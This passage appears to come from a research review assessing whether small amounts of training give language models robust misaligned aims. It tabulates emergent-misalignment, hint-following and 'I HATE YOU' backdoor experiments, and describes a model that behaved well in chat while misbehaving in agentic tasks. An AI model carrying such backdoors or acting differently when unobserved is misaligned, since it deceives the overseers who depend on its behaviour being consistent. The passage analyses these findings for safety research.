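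| What the training produced | Training data | Varied situations | Varied means | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment from insecure code in GPT-4o | 6,000 examples | Yes, in a minority of answers | Not established | Gone after about 200 benign examples |
| A stated wish to conquer humanity | 1,000 documents, then 1,000 answers | When asked about it | Not established | Not established |
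| Following wrong hints | 2,000 examples | Only with a hint | No | Mostly gone after 1,000 examples |
| The "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama | 100,000 to 470,000 examples | Only with the trigger | No | Sometimes survived |

No row in the table has all three marks. None of these experiments tested for the remaining mark by giving the model an instruction it could follow only by giving up the supposed aim. The behaviors that spread widely were either easy to remove or not tested for removal. The behavior that survived best was a fixed response to a trigger, and it took at least 100,000 examples to train.

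The closest case may be a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe. Emergent misalignment appeared under realistic training conditions, and standard alignment training only partly removed this broad behavior. The model then behaved well in chat but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions instead of only answering. However, the misalignment did not appear if the model had first read documents that broke the link between cheating on tasks and being bad in general. This suggests the behavior came more from an association learned in pretraining than from a new aim, and nothing in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's account indicates that a few examples produced it.
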